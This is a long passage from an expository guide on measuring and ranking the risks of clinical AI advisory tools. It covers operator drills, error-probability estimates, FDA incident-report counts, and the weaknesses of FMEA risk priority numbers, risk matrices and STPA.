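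A later HAIKU paper, *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), expands the team's questions into 165 requirements. According to the paper, a spate of "automation-assisted accidents" followed when airlines introduced cockpits with computer displays. Pilots now train to take over whenever automation fails, but it is less clear how this applies when pilot and AI share control. HAIKU worked with prototypes, so its findings show how a role could change but do not measure change over years of real work.

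With the AI Clinician, the shift might take two years. At first, doctors choose a dose and then look at the suggestion. Later they look at the suggestion first and search for reasons to disagree. Eventually a nurse has the suggested dose ready before the doctor arrives, and a doctor who wants a different dose has to explain why and wait for it. Nobody approves these changes, but together they reduce the doctor's time and authority to refuse. A hospital can detect them by checking every six months who proposes the dose, how often doctors depart from the suggestion, and whether they have to justify doing so.

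### Practising an outage

Van de Sande and colleagues suggest "AI-off practice", either in simulation or in routine work with the tool disabled. Simulation is the better choice when the tool helps patients, because switching it off on the ward would deny them that help.

A drill should cover two kinds of outage. If the screen goes blank, staff know the tool has failed, and the drill tests whether they can set a dose without it. If the connection fails and the 04:00 suggestion is still on the screen at 09:00, staff must first notice that it is old. The hospital should record how long they take to notice, how long the patient then waits for a suitable dose, and whom they call for help. Night staff need the drill most because they have fewer colleagues to ask.

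Staff turnover quickly undoes operator training. If junior doctors rotate every six months and the unit holds one drill a year, half of each year's juniors will never take part. New juniors should do the drill in their first weeks on the unit, and the unit should hold another after any major update to the tool.

### Putting a probability on operator error

In human reliability analysis, analysts estimate how likely a person is to make a mistake in a critical task. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual approach. The analyst takes a standard value for the type of task and modifies it for the conditions, such as training, time pressure and the quality of the interface. In its simplest form:

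probability of error = standard value × factor for each condition

Suppose the standard value for choosing a wrong dose is 0.01. If short time multiplies it by 5 and a confusing screen by 2, the probability is 0.10. If the doctor is also out of practice, and that multiplies it by 3, the probability is 0.30. (These numbers are invented.)

Some analysts still use standard values from a 1983 handbook for nuclear control rooms. Skogstad and colleagues say that an AI tool could fit under existing factors for software, task complexity or training, but the people who set the values for those factors did not have AI in mind. The tool and the operator's habits may also change after the analysis. Skogstad and colleagues warn that analysts can easily be too optimistic about people who rarely have to act but must take over in an emergency.

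A single factor for "has an advisory tool" would also hide the pattern in the nurse experiment, where AI helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. Analysts should estimate the two cases separately:

P(error) = P(good advice) × P(error with good advice) + P(bad advice) × P(error with bad advice)

If 3% of a tool's suggestions are bad, and doctors err 2% of the time with good suggestions and 40% of the time with bad ones, their overall error rate is 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.40, or about 3.1%. More than a third of those errors occur with bad suggestions. The error rate during an outage needs a separate estimate.

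Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors designed for AI, or methods that simulate how performance changes over time. Until suitable values exist, a hospital can use results from its own simulations or a figure from elsewhere, such as the 17% of unsafe suggestions that doctors failed to stop in the intensive-care simulation. Either estimate should have a wide uncertainty range.

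### Preparedness or overreliance?

Suppose the AI Clinician suggests more fluid for a patient who already has too much, and the doctor gives it. The record looks the same whether the doctor did not bother to check or could not have refused. The team can find out which by repeating the case in simulation and changing one condition at a time.

| Change | What it means if the doctor now chooses well |
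|---|---|
| Hide the advice | The doctor could have noticed the error: overreliance |
| Explain the tool's weakness beforehand | The doctor lacked knowledge of the tool: preparedness |
| Allow more time | The doctor was too rushed to check: preparedness |
| Remove the need for a consultant's approval | The doctor lacked authority: preparedness |

If none of these changes helps, the doctor probably cannot do the task and needs training in sepsis care before training in the tool. The doctor involved will remember the original case, so the team should use similar cases and several colleagues with the same training.

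More than one change may help. In the nurse experiment, hiding the advice was enough, which suggests overreliance. A briefing on the tool's weak spots might also have worked, in which case both categories would apply. Preparedness should be the primary code when a registrar sees the error but has to follow the suggestion until a consultant calls back, because the approval rule came first and telling the registrar to be more vigilant would achieve nothing. This case also meets the literal test for overreliance, since the registrar noticed the error and still followed the advice.

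The Polish colonoscopy result is easier to classify, if the drop was real. Budzyń and colleagues attribute it to a human tendency to over-rely on such tools, but on days without AI, endoscopists had no advice to follow and could not take a lack of alerts as reassurance. The drop therefore belongs under preparedness. A reminder to question the tool's advice would not have helped on those days, but regular practice without the tool might have.

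## Counting events in tests and incident reports

Once a team has sorted its scenarios into categories, the number of scenarios in a category is no evidence of how often that category causes trouble. Suppose the list for the AI Clinician has one interface scenario, in which the screen does not show which hours a suggestion covers, and this misleads doctors 12 times a year. If an analyst splits it into three scenarios, one each for the day, evening and night shifts, the category's scenario count triples, but the screen still misleads doctors 12 times a year.

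To learn how often something happens, the team has to count events in tests or in reports of real incidents, then divide the count by the exposure.

### Four unsafe decisions in old records

Festor and colleagues searched old hospital records for four kinds of unsafe decision by clinicians. The table lists the four kinds from most events to fewest.

| Unsafe decision | Events | Decisions where it was possible | Rate |
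|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid for a patient with low pressure | 15,630 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum fluid for a patient with adequate pressure who already has too much | 3,517 | 9,409 | 37.4% |
| Maximum vasopressor for a patient with high pressure | 2,986 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid for a patient with low pressure and signs of too little fluid | 356 | 661 | 53.8% |

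The last row has the fewest events but ties with the first row for the highest rate. The maximum vasopressor dose ranks third by count but last by rate. A hospital needs the counts to know how many decisions a new safeguard would affect, while a doctor treating a patient with low blood pressure would learn more from the rates.

Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. (The four rows add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more. Decisions that fit two rows explain at most 356 of the difference, so one of the figures is probably wrong.) At about 84% of the data points, the patient's condition ruled out all four decisions. Among the rest, the rate was about 14%.

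At the same data points, the AI Clinician would have recommended one of the four 20,079 times, about 7% less often than clinicians chose them. It did better in three of the four scenarios. In the scenario with only 661 decisions, the difference could have been due to chance. The other differences are less certain than they look, because the team's statistical test treats every decision as independent, while successive decisions about one patient tend to be alike.

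The team then retrained the program. The new version still earned the usual reward for a patient's survival, but it lost 30 points for every recorded decision that met one of the four definitions. The team set this penalty by trial and error. The retrained program recommended unsafe options 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the clinicians' total but only 6% fewer than the original program's. It suggested low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that clinicians had left untreated.

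After retraining, the program's score on the developers' scale of expected reward fell modestly, from 99.5 to 90, while clinicians scored about 0. Some of that drop was inevitable because the new scale subtracts penalties that the old one did not include.

These results are encouraging, but the team counted unsafe recommendations in its training data, using the same definitions it had used for the penalties. The drop shows that the penalties changed the program's choices, but only a test on new patients could show whether the improvement extends to them. The four definitions also omit some hazards, such as giving rapid fluid infusions to patients with heart failure.

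A lower total can hide new errors, just as a better average can after an update. Analysts should separately count the cases in which the tool recommended an unsafe dose and the clinician chose a safe one.

### What a few events can show

Few hospitals can test a tool on a million decisions. Suppose a tool makes no dangerous suggestion in 300 test cases. Its true failure rate need not be zero. If the chance of a dangerous suggestion is *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

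(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The upper 95% bound is therefore about 1%, or one dangerous suggestion in 100. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. To lower it to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

A rate estimated from only a few events is very uncertain. If a hospital records two events in 10,000 uses of a tool, the estimated rate is 2 per 10,000, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 7 per 10,000. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more events if the true rate were at the lower limit, and the same chance of seeing two or fewer if it were at the upper limit. If four events occurred in the next 10,000 uses, the hospital would have no good evidence that the tool had become more dangerous, even though the count had doubled.

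Both calculations assume that every case carries the same risk, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that someone would notice every failure. The test cases must also resemble the cases in which staff will use the tool. Hospital tests often break these assumptions:

- If the 300 cases are ten time blocks from each of 30 patients, and a flaw tends to affect all of a patient's blocks, the test is closer to 30 trials than 300. The bound rises to about 10%.
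- If only 12 of the 300 patients have kidney failure, the 1% bound does not apply to that group. Even with no failures among the 12, their rate could be above 20%.
- If the developers update the tool halfway through, only the later cases are a direct test of the version that staff will use.

The same caution applies to experiments on operators. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors failed to stop the unsafe suggestion in 17% of 76 trials. Even if the trials were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 27%.

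### A live tool with a known number of uses

Tools in daily use rarely have both an event count and an exposure available. One exception is a language model that advised staff at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, evaluated in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Staff could press a button to send a patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and read its comments before finalising their own plan. They used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024.

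Physicians reviewed 1,469 of the consultations, and the rate of "events" depends on which stage one counts:

| What happened | Consultations | Share of the 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gave advice that reviewers considered potentially harmful | 115 | 7.8% (95% interval 6.5% to 9.3%) |
| The clinician adopted that advice fully or partly | 67 | 4.6% |
| The patient came to harm as a result | None found | 0% |

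An incident system that records only injuries would have recorded nothing here, although the tool gave potentially harmful advice about once in every 13 consultations. The absence of injuries is also limited evidence of safety. By the calculation above, none in 67 is compatible with an injury rate of up to about 4% when clinicians follow such advice. The tool also reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 consultations, which a count of harmful advice alone would leave out.

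*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a later trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients. The investigators found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and linked no serious adverse events to the tool. The trial is better evidence about patients' outcomes than the review of notes, but it does not invalidate the 7.8%, which measures the quality of the advice.

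Clinicians could choose among four kinds of response, from a short summary to a full consultation, but the reviewers assessed only the full consultations. Applying the 7.8% to all 36,670 uses would give about 2,900 harmful recommendations in three months, but that total may be wrong because the shorter responses may have had a different error rate. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so the 7.8% is more useful as an example of measurement than as an estimate for current models.

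None of the study's 14 patients aged 60 or over received harmful advice, and Agweyu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0% to 0%. An exact calculation gives 0% to 23%, so the results for this group are compatible with a rate of harmful advice nearly three times the overall rate.

### Device problems and use problems

For most tools, nobody reviews a sample of ordinary uses, so analysts have to rely on incident reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, collects such reports in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

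Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 about 25 machine-learning devices. Sixteen percent of the reports described actual harm. Two coders divided the reports into problems with the device and problems with how people used it.

| | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |
| Use problem | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
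| **Total** | **43** | **223** | **266** | **16%** |

Device problems accounted for about three-quarters of the harmful events, but a report of a use problem was 4.2 times as likely to describe harm as a report of a device problem (95% interval 2.5 to 7). A regulator trying to reduce the total number of harmful events might start with the devices, even though a single new report is more concerning if it describes a use problem.

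The 4.2 figure compares reports, so differences in what people report may explain part of it. A manufacturer has to report a broken part that could injure someone, even if nobody was hurt. But when a doctor misreads a screen and notices the mistake a minute later, probably nobody reports it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there were 1,000 device problems, of which 33 harmed someone, and 1,000 use problems, of which ten did. If people reported every harmful event, along with 215 of the harmless device problems and eight of the harmless use problems, the reports would match the table above exactly. Yet device problems would be more than three times as likely to cause harm, at 3.3% compared with 1%. Nobody knows the real totals, so the 4.2 figure cannot show which kind of problem is more dangerous when it occurs.

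One mammography device supplied 184 of the 266 reports (69%). Most of its problems were mechanical, such as a scanner arm that moved without a command, and had little to do with machine learning. These problems also inflate the category for problems with the data a device takes in, where the coders put 218 events (82%). In 203 of those events, the device failed to capture any data, often because something had broken. Only 15 involved faulty data. The coders attributed 25 events to errors in the algorithm.

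Some of the 18 use problems more closely resemble problems that could arise with an advisory tool. In five, people who were having a heart attack used a home heart monitor that showed a normal heart rhythm. The monitor can detect rhythm disturbances but not heart attacks. At least one of the five put off seeking help because of the result. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error, but a coder applying the tests for the seven causes might choose preparedness or interface, since the users did not know that a normal rhythm does not rule out a heart attack.

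Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports. They have an interest in whether a problem is attributed to the device or the user, and the coders had no independent way to check the attribution.

### Reports without exposure

The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that the database's reports are not meant for evaluating rates of adverse events or changes in those rates. The agency's *Device Adverse Event Overview* adds that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, late, unverified or biased.

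Incident counts can mislead when the number of uses is unknown. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about a sinus surgery device in the roughly three years before its manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, and has received at least 100 since, according to the 2026 special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The increase deserves investigation. But if surgeons had used the new version in 12 or 13 times as many operations, the rate of reports per operation would be about the same. Publicity about AI could also have made people more likely to report problems. Without the number of operations, nobody can tell from these counts whether the software made the device more dangerous.

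Comparisons between devices also lack exposure data. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a list of 823 AI devices. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples had the most reports, with 319, and a blood glucose monitor was second with 275. Three of the microbe reports described an injury, compared with 42 of the glucose reports. Another type of device had 19 reports, of which 16 described injuries. Babic and colleagues point out that a company with many reports may be more diligent about filing them.

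They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown, the four device types with the most reports make up only 82%.

Even the number of reports depends on how researchers search. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 reports about 691 devices, roughly half as many as Babic and colleagues found, although they searched the database in November 2024. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) gives a figure of at least 1,401 for 2021 to October 2025. The searches covered different lists of devices and different years, so these differences do not show that AI devices became safer and then more dangerous.

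Researchers also disagree about what counts as an AI device. The analysis of the 266 reports excluded blood glucose meters because researchers found no evidence of machine learning in the approval documents. Removing the glucose monitor from Babic and colleagues' data would cut the total by 29% and the number of injuries by half.

Such a search is even harder in most countries. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, looked at the databases of 20 regulators and found that most did not mark which devices use AI. Some were closed to the public, and the British register did not disclose device names. The FDA keeps a list of AI devices, but Ong and colleagues doubt that all of them belong on it.

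### Reports too thin to classify

Even a report in the right database can be of little use if it lacks basic details. None of the 943 reports in the study by Babic and colleagues included the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. Without the occupation, an analyst may be unable to tell whether the operator was a patient at home or a specialist, and therefore what the operator could have been expected to notice.

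The FDA's three labels (malfunction, injury and death) can also mislead. Two of the 943 reports were labeled "death", but in one the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other there was no indication that the device was involved. Some "malfunctions" were user errors, such as testing blood with an expired strip.

In another case, software for analysing blood flow to the heart gave a reassuring result for a patient who later had serious chest pain. A scan showed that the result was wrong, and the patient was urgently referred for a cardiac procedure. The company traced the error to one of its analysts and found no fault in the software. Babic and colleagues therefore consider the label "injury" inaccurate, which makes sense if the aim is to judge the software alone. In a hazard analysis, however, the analyst is part of the system, and relabelling the event would leave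 out a failure that the hospital needs to know about.

The cause of a reported event can remain in dispute. Modern Diplomacy describes 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms. None of the reports mentioned an injury, and the company attributed some of them to user confusion. Someone who has only the reports cannot tell whether the algorithm missed the rhythm, the screen was unclear or the user misunderstood it, and each of these causes would be counted in a different category.

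Some failures do not show up in any single report. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 turn out to have it. The tool is badly wrong, but no individual prediction proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease can still be healthy. Babic and colleagues use this example to argue that a system built around individual events will miss errors visible only across a group. Similarly, if the AI Clinician recommended slightly too much fluid for everyone with kidney disease, each dose might look defensible, and no doctor would have a reason to file a report.

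### Why silence is not safety

Lin and colleagues found no reports for 655 of the 691 devices they studied. Some of those devices may be very safe, and others may hardly be in use. Time on the market also matters. Only 2% of the devices that the FDA had cleared since 2021 had any reports, compared with 7% of the older ones, which had been on the market for many more years.

Recalls suggest that a lack of incident reports is sometimes misleading. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43. It also searched the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for warning signs, and found none for 22 of the recalled devices.

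Incident reports still give some indication of which devices are recalled. Half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. Problems with use were associated with about three times the risk of recall, and so were reports coded "insufficient information". A report with little detail therefore does not necessarily mean the problem was trivial. But both risk estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals from just under 1 (no difference) to more than 10.

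Recall counts need to be interpreted as carefully as report counts. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 40 devices accounted for 113 recalls, and a single device had 27. A company may also recall a product for a harmless labelling error. MedTech Dive describes a study of 950 AI devices in which about 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation, so a clean record gives a hospital little assurance about a tool authorised only months ago.

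Events can be missing from the FDA's database because they were never reported or were reported late. More than 95% of its reports come from manufacturers, according to Regulatory Focus, so an event that a hospital never mentions to the manufacturer will usually not appear there. Manufacturers have 30 days to file most reports, but a study of about 4.4 million reports found that they are frequently late (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025), so an analyst who searches too soon will miss some events.

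Staff who use advisory tools may not see anything to report. A doctor who rejects a bad dose recommendation has done the job properly, and the patient is fine. Babic and colleagues suggest that physicians who find a tool useless may simply ignore it, and that neither they nor the manufacturer would regard this as a malfunction. When a doctor follows a bad recommendation and a very sick patient dies, the death may seem to result from the illness. Incident records can therefore miss both the errors that doctors catch and the ones that nobody recognises.

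### Records that a hospital can count

A hospital can collect better data on its own tool than any national database offers. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say an incident report about AI should include the software version, the state of the input data, the tool's output, the user's response, what happened to the patient and, where possible, the exposure. For the AI Clinician, the report should also record how long the doctor had to decide and what dose the doctor would have chosen without the tool, two details that incident reports usually omit.

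The tool can log most of the exposure automatically. For each suggestion, the hospital needs the time, the tool's version, the patient's main readings and whether anyone opened the screen. The hospital should exclude suggestions that nobody saw when it calculates the rate of overreliance, but include them when it calculates how often the tool gives bad advice. It should count outages per hour of operation.

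The hospital can then estimate how many dangerous suggestions go unreported. Suppose doctors see 20,000 suggestions in a year and report four as dangerous. Two senior doctors review a random sample of 500 and find five that were dangerous. That 1% rate would mean about 200 in the year. With only five events, the 95% interval is wide, from about 65 to 470, but even the lowest figure is 16 times the number doctors reported.

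The reviewers should not know which suggestions staff had reported, or what happened to the patients afterwards. They also need to look separately at rare but important groups, because a random sample of 500 might include only a few patients with kidney failure. If the hospital samples such patients more heavily, it has to give each of them less weight when calculating the overall rate.

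## Ranking scenarios for mitigation

A hospital can't fix everything at once, and it will have measured rates for a few of its scenarios and only opinions about the rest. FMEA teams usually rank scenarios by risk priority number, the product of each scenario's three ratings. The table shows three scenarios for the AI Clinician, with illustrative ratings.

| Scenario | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
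|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night staff enter fluid totals late; tool suggests too much fluid | 5 | 8 | 5 | 200 |
| Screen does not show which hours the 08:00 suggestion covers; doctor takes a collapse for a passing dip | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| Pressure sensor sits too low and reads too high; tool suggests no vasopressor | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |

The misplaced sensor ranks last, although it has the highest severity. If the team raised its occurrence rating from 3 to 4, its risk priority number would become 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 and it would rank first. If every rating could be one point too high or too low, the number could range from 96 to 320 for the sensor, 112 to 324 for the late fluid totals and 105 to 315 for the screen. These ranges overlap so much that the three scenarios are effectively tied.

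Teams often use a cut-off as well. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* describes a team that looked further only at failures scoring 100 or more, partly to keep the number manageable. That reason is sensible, but it makes the cut-off depend on how much time the staff have. In the earlier FMEA table for the AI Clinician, the suggestion of maximum fluid for an overloaded patient scored 96, so this cut-off would have excluded it.

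### Why the multiplication is unsound

The ratings are ordinal, so they only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. On the occurrence scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in the rating, from 1 to 10, corresponds to a 500-fold increase in frequency, from 0.01% to 5%. Each additional point roughly doubles the frequency.

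If the team replaces the occurrence ratings with numbers that double at each step and leaves the detection ratings alone, it still has to decide how much worse each step in severity is. If the harm doubles with each step, the late fluid totals rank first, the sensor second and the screen third. If it triples, the sensor ranks first, the screen second and the fluid totals last, which reverses the original order. Both rankings are consistent with every judgement the team made about which outcome is worse. The original ranking also depended on a judgement about how much worse each outcome is, which the team never discussed.

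Very different scenarios can also get the same score when severity, occurrence and detection ratings are multiplied. An undetectable fatal error that almost never happens scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, and a constant nuisance can also score 2 × 10 × 5 = 100.

### How far raters agree

The arithmetic matters more because teams do not agree closely on the ratings. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* describes a working group from several institutions that scored failures in radiotherapy. The members agreed on what each failure mode meant but not on all the scores. Even after discussion, they found it harder to agree on detection than on severity or occurrence. Detection is likely to be at least as hard to rate for an advisory tool, because whether someone catches an error depends on which doctor is on duty and how busy the ward is.

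Scores can also depend on the raters' professional backgrounds. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, scores were more consistent within one group of raters than when a second group joined. The study suggests that medical physicists and radiation therapists may understand quality checks differently, and that experience with only 15 patients may have been too little. A hospital that lets only its engineers rate the AI Clinician may therefore get consistent scores that its nurses would dispute.

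Wording can change a score even within one analysis. Waseem and colleagues rate "data corruption" 8 for difficulty of detection, which gives a risk priority number of 384. They rate "data integrity issues" 3, which gives 216, although they define that category to include unnoticed corruption.

Many teams discuss their scores until they reach a consensus and then keep only the result. The surface-guided radiotherapy team did this and did not formally record how much its two physicists' initial scores differed. It would be better to keep the individual scores and calculate the highest and lowest risk priority numbers they allow for each scenario. If two scenarios' ranges overlap almost completely, the team has no basis for ranking one above the other.

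Measurements can replace some of the opinion in these rankings. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* proposes that radiotherapy clinics estimate occurrence and detection from their own quality-control data. A hospital could do the same by reviewing a sample of the AI Clinician's suggestions, but a small sample would give an imprecise estimate. In the earlier example of five dangerous suggestions in a sample of 500, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.4%. That interval is nearly three points wide on a scale where each point doubles the frequency, and a change of one point was enough to move the sensor from last place to first.

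The list of scenarios also needs checking, because a scenario that nobody wrote down gets no rating. For *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had two teams at a British hospital each carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. They then made three checks that any hospital could copy: they compared the teams' maps of the process with what they observed on the wards, showed the findings to other staff, and compared the findings with the hospital's incident reports.

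### Action-priority tables

An action-priority table uses the same three ratings but does not multiply them. The team decides in advance which combinations of ratings deserve high, medium or low priority, then looks up each scenario. American and German car-industry bodies replaced the risk priority number with such a table in their joint 2019 FMEA handbook. The table below is a simple example.

| Severity | High priority if | Otherwise |
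|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Detection is 5 or more | Medium |
| 7–8 | Occurrence is 6 or more and detection is 5 or more | Medium |
| 1–6 | Never | Medium if occurrence is 6 or more; low if not |

The misplaced sensor gets high priority, and the other two scenarios get medium. Raising the sensor's occurrence rating from 3 to 4 no longer changes its priority. With the table, the team must also state openly how it weighs a rare death against a common nuisance, and clinicians can challenge that choice before anyone knows which scenarios it favours.

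The boundaries are still a matter of judgement. If the team lowered the sensor's severity from 9 to 8, its priority would drop to medium. The table also produces large groups of tied scenarios, and the team needs some other way to choose among them. These ties lose little information, since the differences between 189, 192 and 200 were not meaningful.

### Severity-by-probability matrices

A risk matrix puts each scenario in a grid of severity against probability, leaving out detection. The best-known example comes from MIL-STD-882, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety. Its matrix has four levels of severity, from catastrophic (1) to negligible (4), and six of probability, from frequent (A) to eliminated (F), so a frequent catastrophe is 1A. The Naval Postgraduate School team combined likelihood and impact in a similar way to produce its low, moderate and high ratings for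 air-defence aids.

The current version of MIL-STD-882 appears to be revision E of 2012, amended by Change 1 in September 2023. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists that version as active, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) still cited revision E in May 2026. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a Defense Department review had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the department had not yet decided whether to write a revision F or rely on outside standards.

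*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) states that MIL-STD-882E contains no guidance on AI. The Air Force drafted a revision F in 2021 because software hazard analysis had long assumed that software behaves deterministically, and the cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking". But the draft's matrix for rating the criticality of AI functions was still unfinished. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a guide for people who work on defence purchasing, says that analysts must assess hazards from AI under the standard. The two accounts are compatible because the standard can require this assessment without explaining how to estimate the probability of bad advice.

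*A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021) collects the main criticisms of risk matrices. This MIT thesis, which Leveson supervised, draws on 23 interviews with people who manage risk in and around the Defense Department.

The first criticism is that the boxes are too coarse. In an earlier edition of MIL-STD-882, "remote" covered everything from one in a million to one in a thousand, so two catastrophic scenarios in that box could differ almost a thousandfold in frequency. A scenario just above the boundary would also look worse than a nearly identical one just below it.

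The probabilities may also be badly wrong, especially for new technology. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would fail once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two caught fire within 52,000 flight hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. A matrix that used Boeing's figure would have rated the battery as low risk without giving anyone a reason to doubt the figure.

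People's estimates can also be biased. They may judge a scenario likely because it is easy to imagine, or play down a risk because the remedy is expensive. Several of Gregorian and Yoo's interviewees described risk reviews as paperwork, with briefings designed to "make the boss happy". Organisations working on the same project sometimes used grids of different sizes or defined "low probability" differently, so they could disagree about priorities without realising why.

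Defenders of the matrix make more modest claims for it. Gregorian and Yoo cite Talbot, who argues that it promotes discussion, brings some consistency and shows decision-makers the largest risks on one page, and that the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. Some of the managers they interviewed agreed. The matrix can also help decide who may accept a risk. The Defense Department specifies this authority in separate instructions, and a hospital could similarly let a ward manager accept medium risks and require the medical director's signature for high ones.

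This defence is valid if the hospital treats the matrix as a record of a decision. Each entry should then give the evidence for its probability, such as "two events in 10,000 uses" or "no data, opinion of three doctors", because a guess and a measurement otherwise look the same in the matrix.

### Ranking the results of STPA

STPA assigns no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas explain that analysts can calculate the probability of a failure only if failures are stochastic, meaning they follow a statistical pattern. A metal part that wears out may fit this assumption, but in their view software and people do not. Software with a design flaw does the wrong thing every time the triggering conditions occur, and a doctor's decision depends on what the doctor knows and believes.

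This is a good argument against inventing a failure probability for a tool before anyone has used it, but it is less convincing once a hospital has data. Although the AI Clinician always gives the same suggestion for the same readings, patients vary, so a hospital can measure how often the tool's suggestions are unsafe.

Without any ranking, the output of STPA can be overwhelming. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, notes that an analysis can produce hundreds or thousands of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. The guide adapts the risk priority number to sort them in two stages. The first ranks the unsafe control actions:

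priority of action = severity × time to respond × strength of knowledge

Analysts then write loss scenarios only for the actions that score high enough, and rank those:

priority of scenario = priority of action × likelihood × strength of knowledge

Each factor is scored from 1 to 5. A higher score means more severe damage, less time to respond, a more frequent event, or weaker knowledge (for the two knowledge factors).

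In one unsafe control action, a clinician does not start a vasopressor for a patient with low blood pressure. With illustrative ratings of 5 for severity, 4 for time and 2 for knowledge, the action scores 5 × 4 × 2 = 40. In one scenario, the nurse is busy and does not see the order. This happens fairly often and the ward understands it well, so it gets 4 for likelihood and 2 for knowledge, which gives 40 × 4 × 2 = 320. In another, the doctor does not know which hours the 08:00 suggestion covers. The team thinks this is rare but has little evidence, so it gets 2 for likelihood and 4 for knowledge, which also gives 320.

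Giving weight to ignorance improves on FMEA, where a team that knows nothing about a scenario can rate it as rare. But the two scenarios need different responses. The hospital should act on the missed orders, but in the other scenario it should first observe how doctors read the screen. The team should therefore report the knowledge ratings next to the total.

The formula also multiplies five ordinal ratings where FMEA multiplies three, and it reintroduces the likelihood estimate that Leveson and Thomas wanted to avoid. The early screening may remove an action that looks minor before anyone writes the scenario showing how it could kill a patient. Berger wants system experts closely involved for this reason, and admits that the method shifts work towards estimating the ratings without reducing the total. The benefit comes later, when designers turn the results into requirements.

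Gregorian and Yoo keep the military matrix but replace probability with mitigation effectiveness, a score based on the kinds of safeguard that analysts have found for a scenario. A design change that makes the scenario less likely scores 3, a way to detect it and respond scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. Analysts add up the scores, counting each kind of safeguard only once. The table shows how the totals correspond to the probability levels in MIL-STD-882.

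| Safeguards | Total | Corresponding probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Frequent |
| Training or procedures only | 1 | Probable |
| Detection, with or without training; or a design change alone | 2–3 | Occasional |
| A design change plus either training or detection | 4–5 | Remote |
| All three kinds | 6 | Improbable |
| The scenario can no longer happen | None given | Eliminated |

The advantage is that analysts can answer the question before anyone uses the tool. For example, they can check whether the screen shows which hours the 08:00 suggestion covers without knowing how often a doctor will misread it.

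However, the score records which kinds of safeguard exist and reflects little about how well they work. If the developers add the hours in small print, the hospital sets an alert that doctors routinely dismiss, and everyone attends a ten-minute briefing, the scenario scores 6. It counts as "improbable" even if doctors misread the screen every week. Gregorian and Yoo concede that they chose the 1-2-3 scale for simplicity and that nobody knows how much more effective one kind of safeguard is than another.

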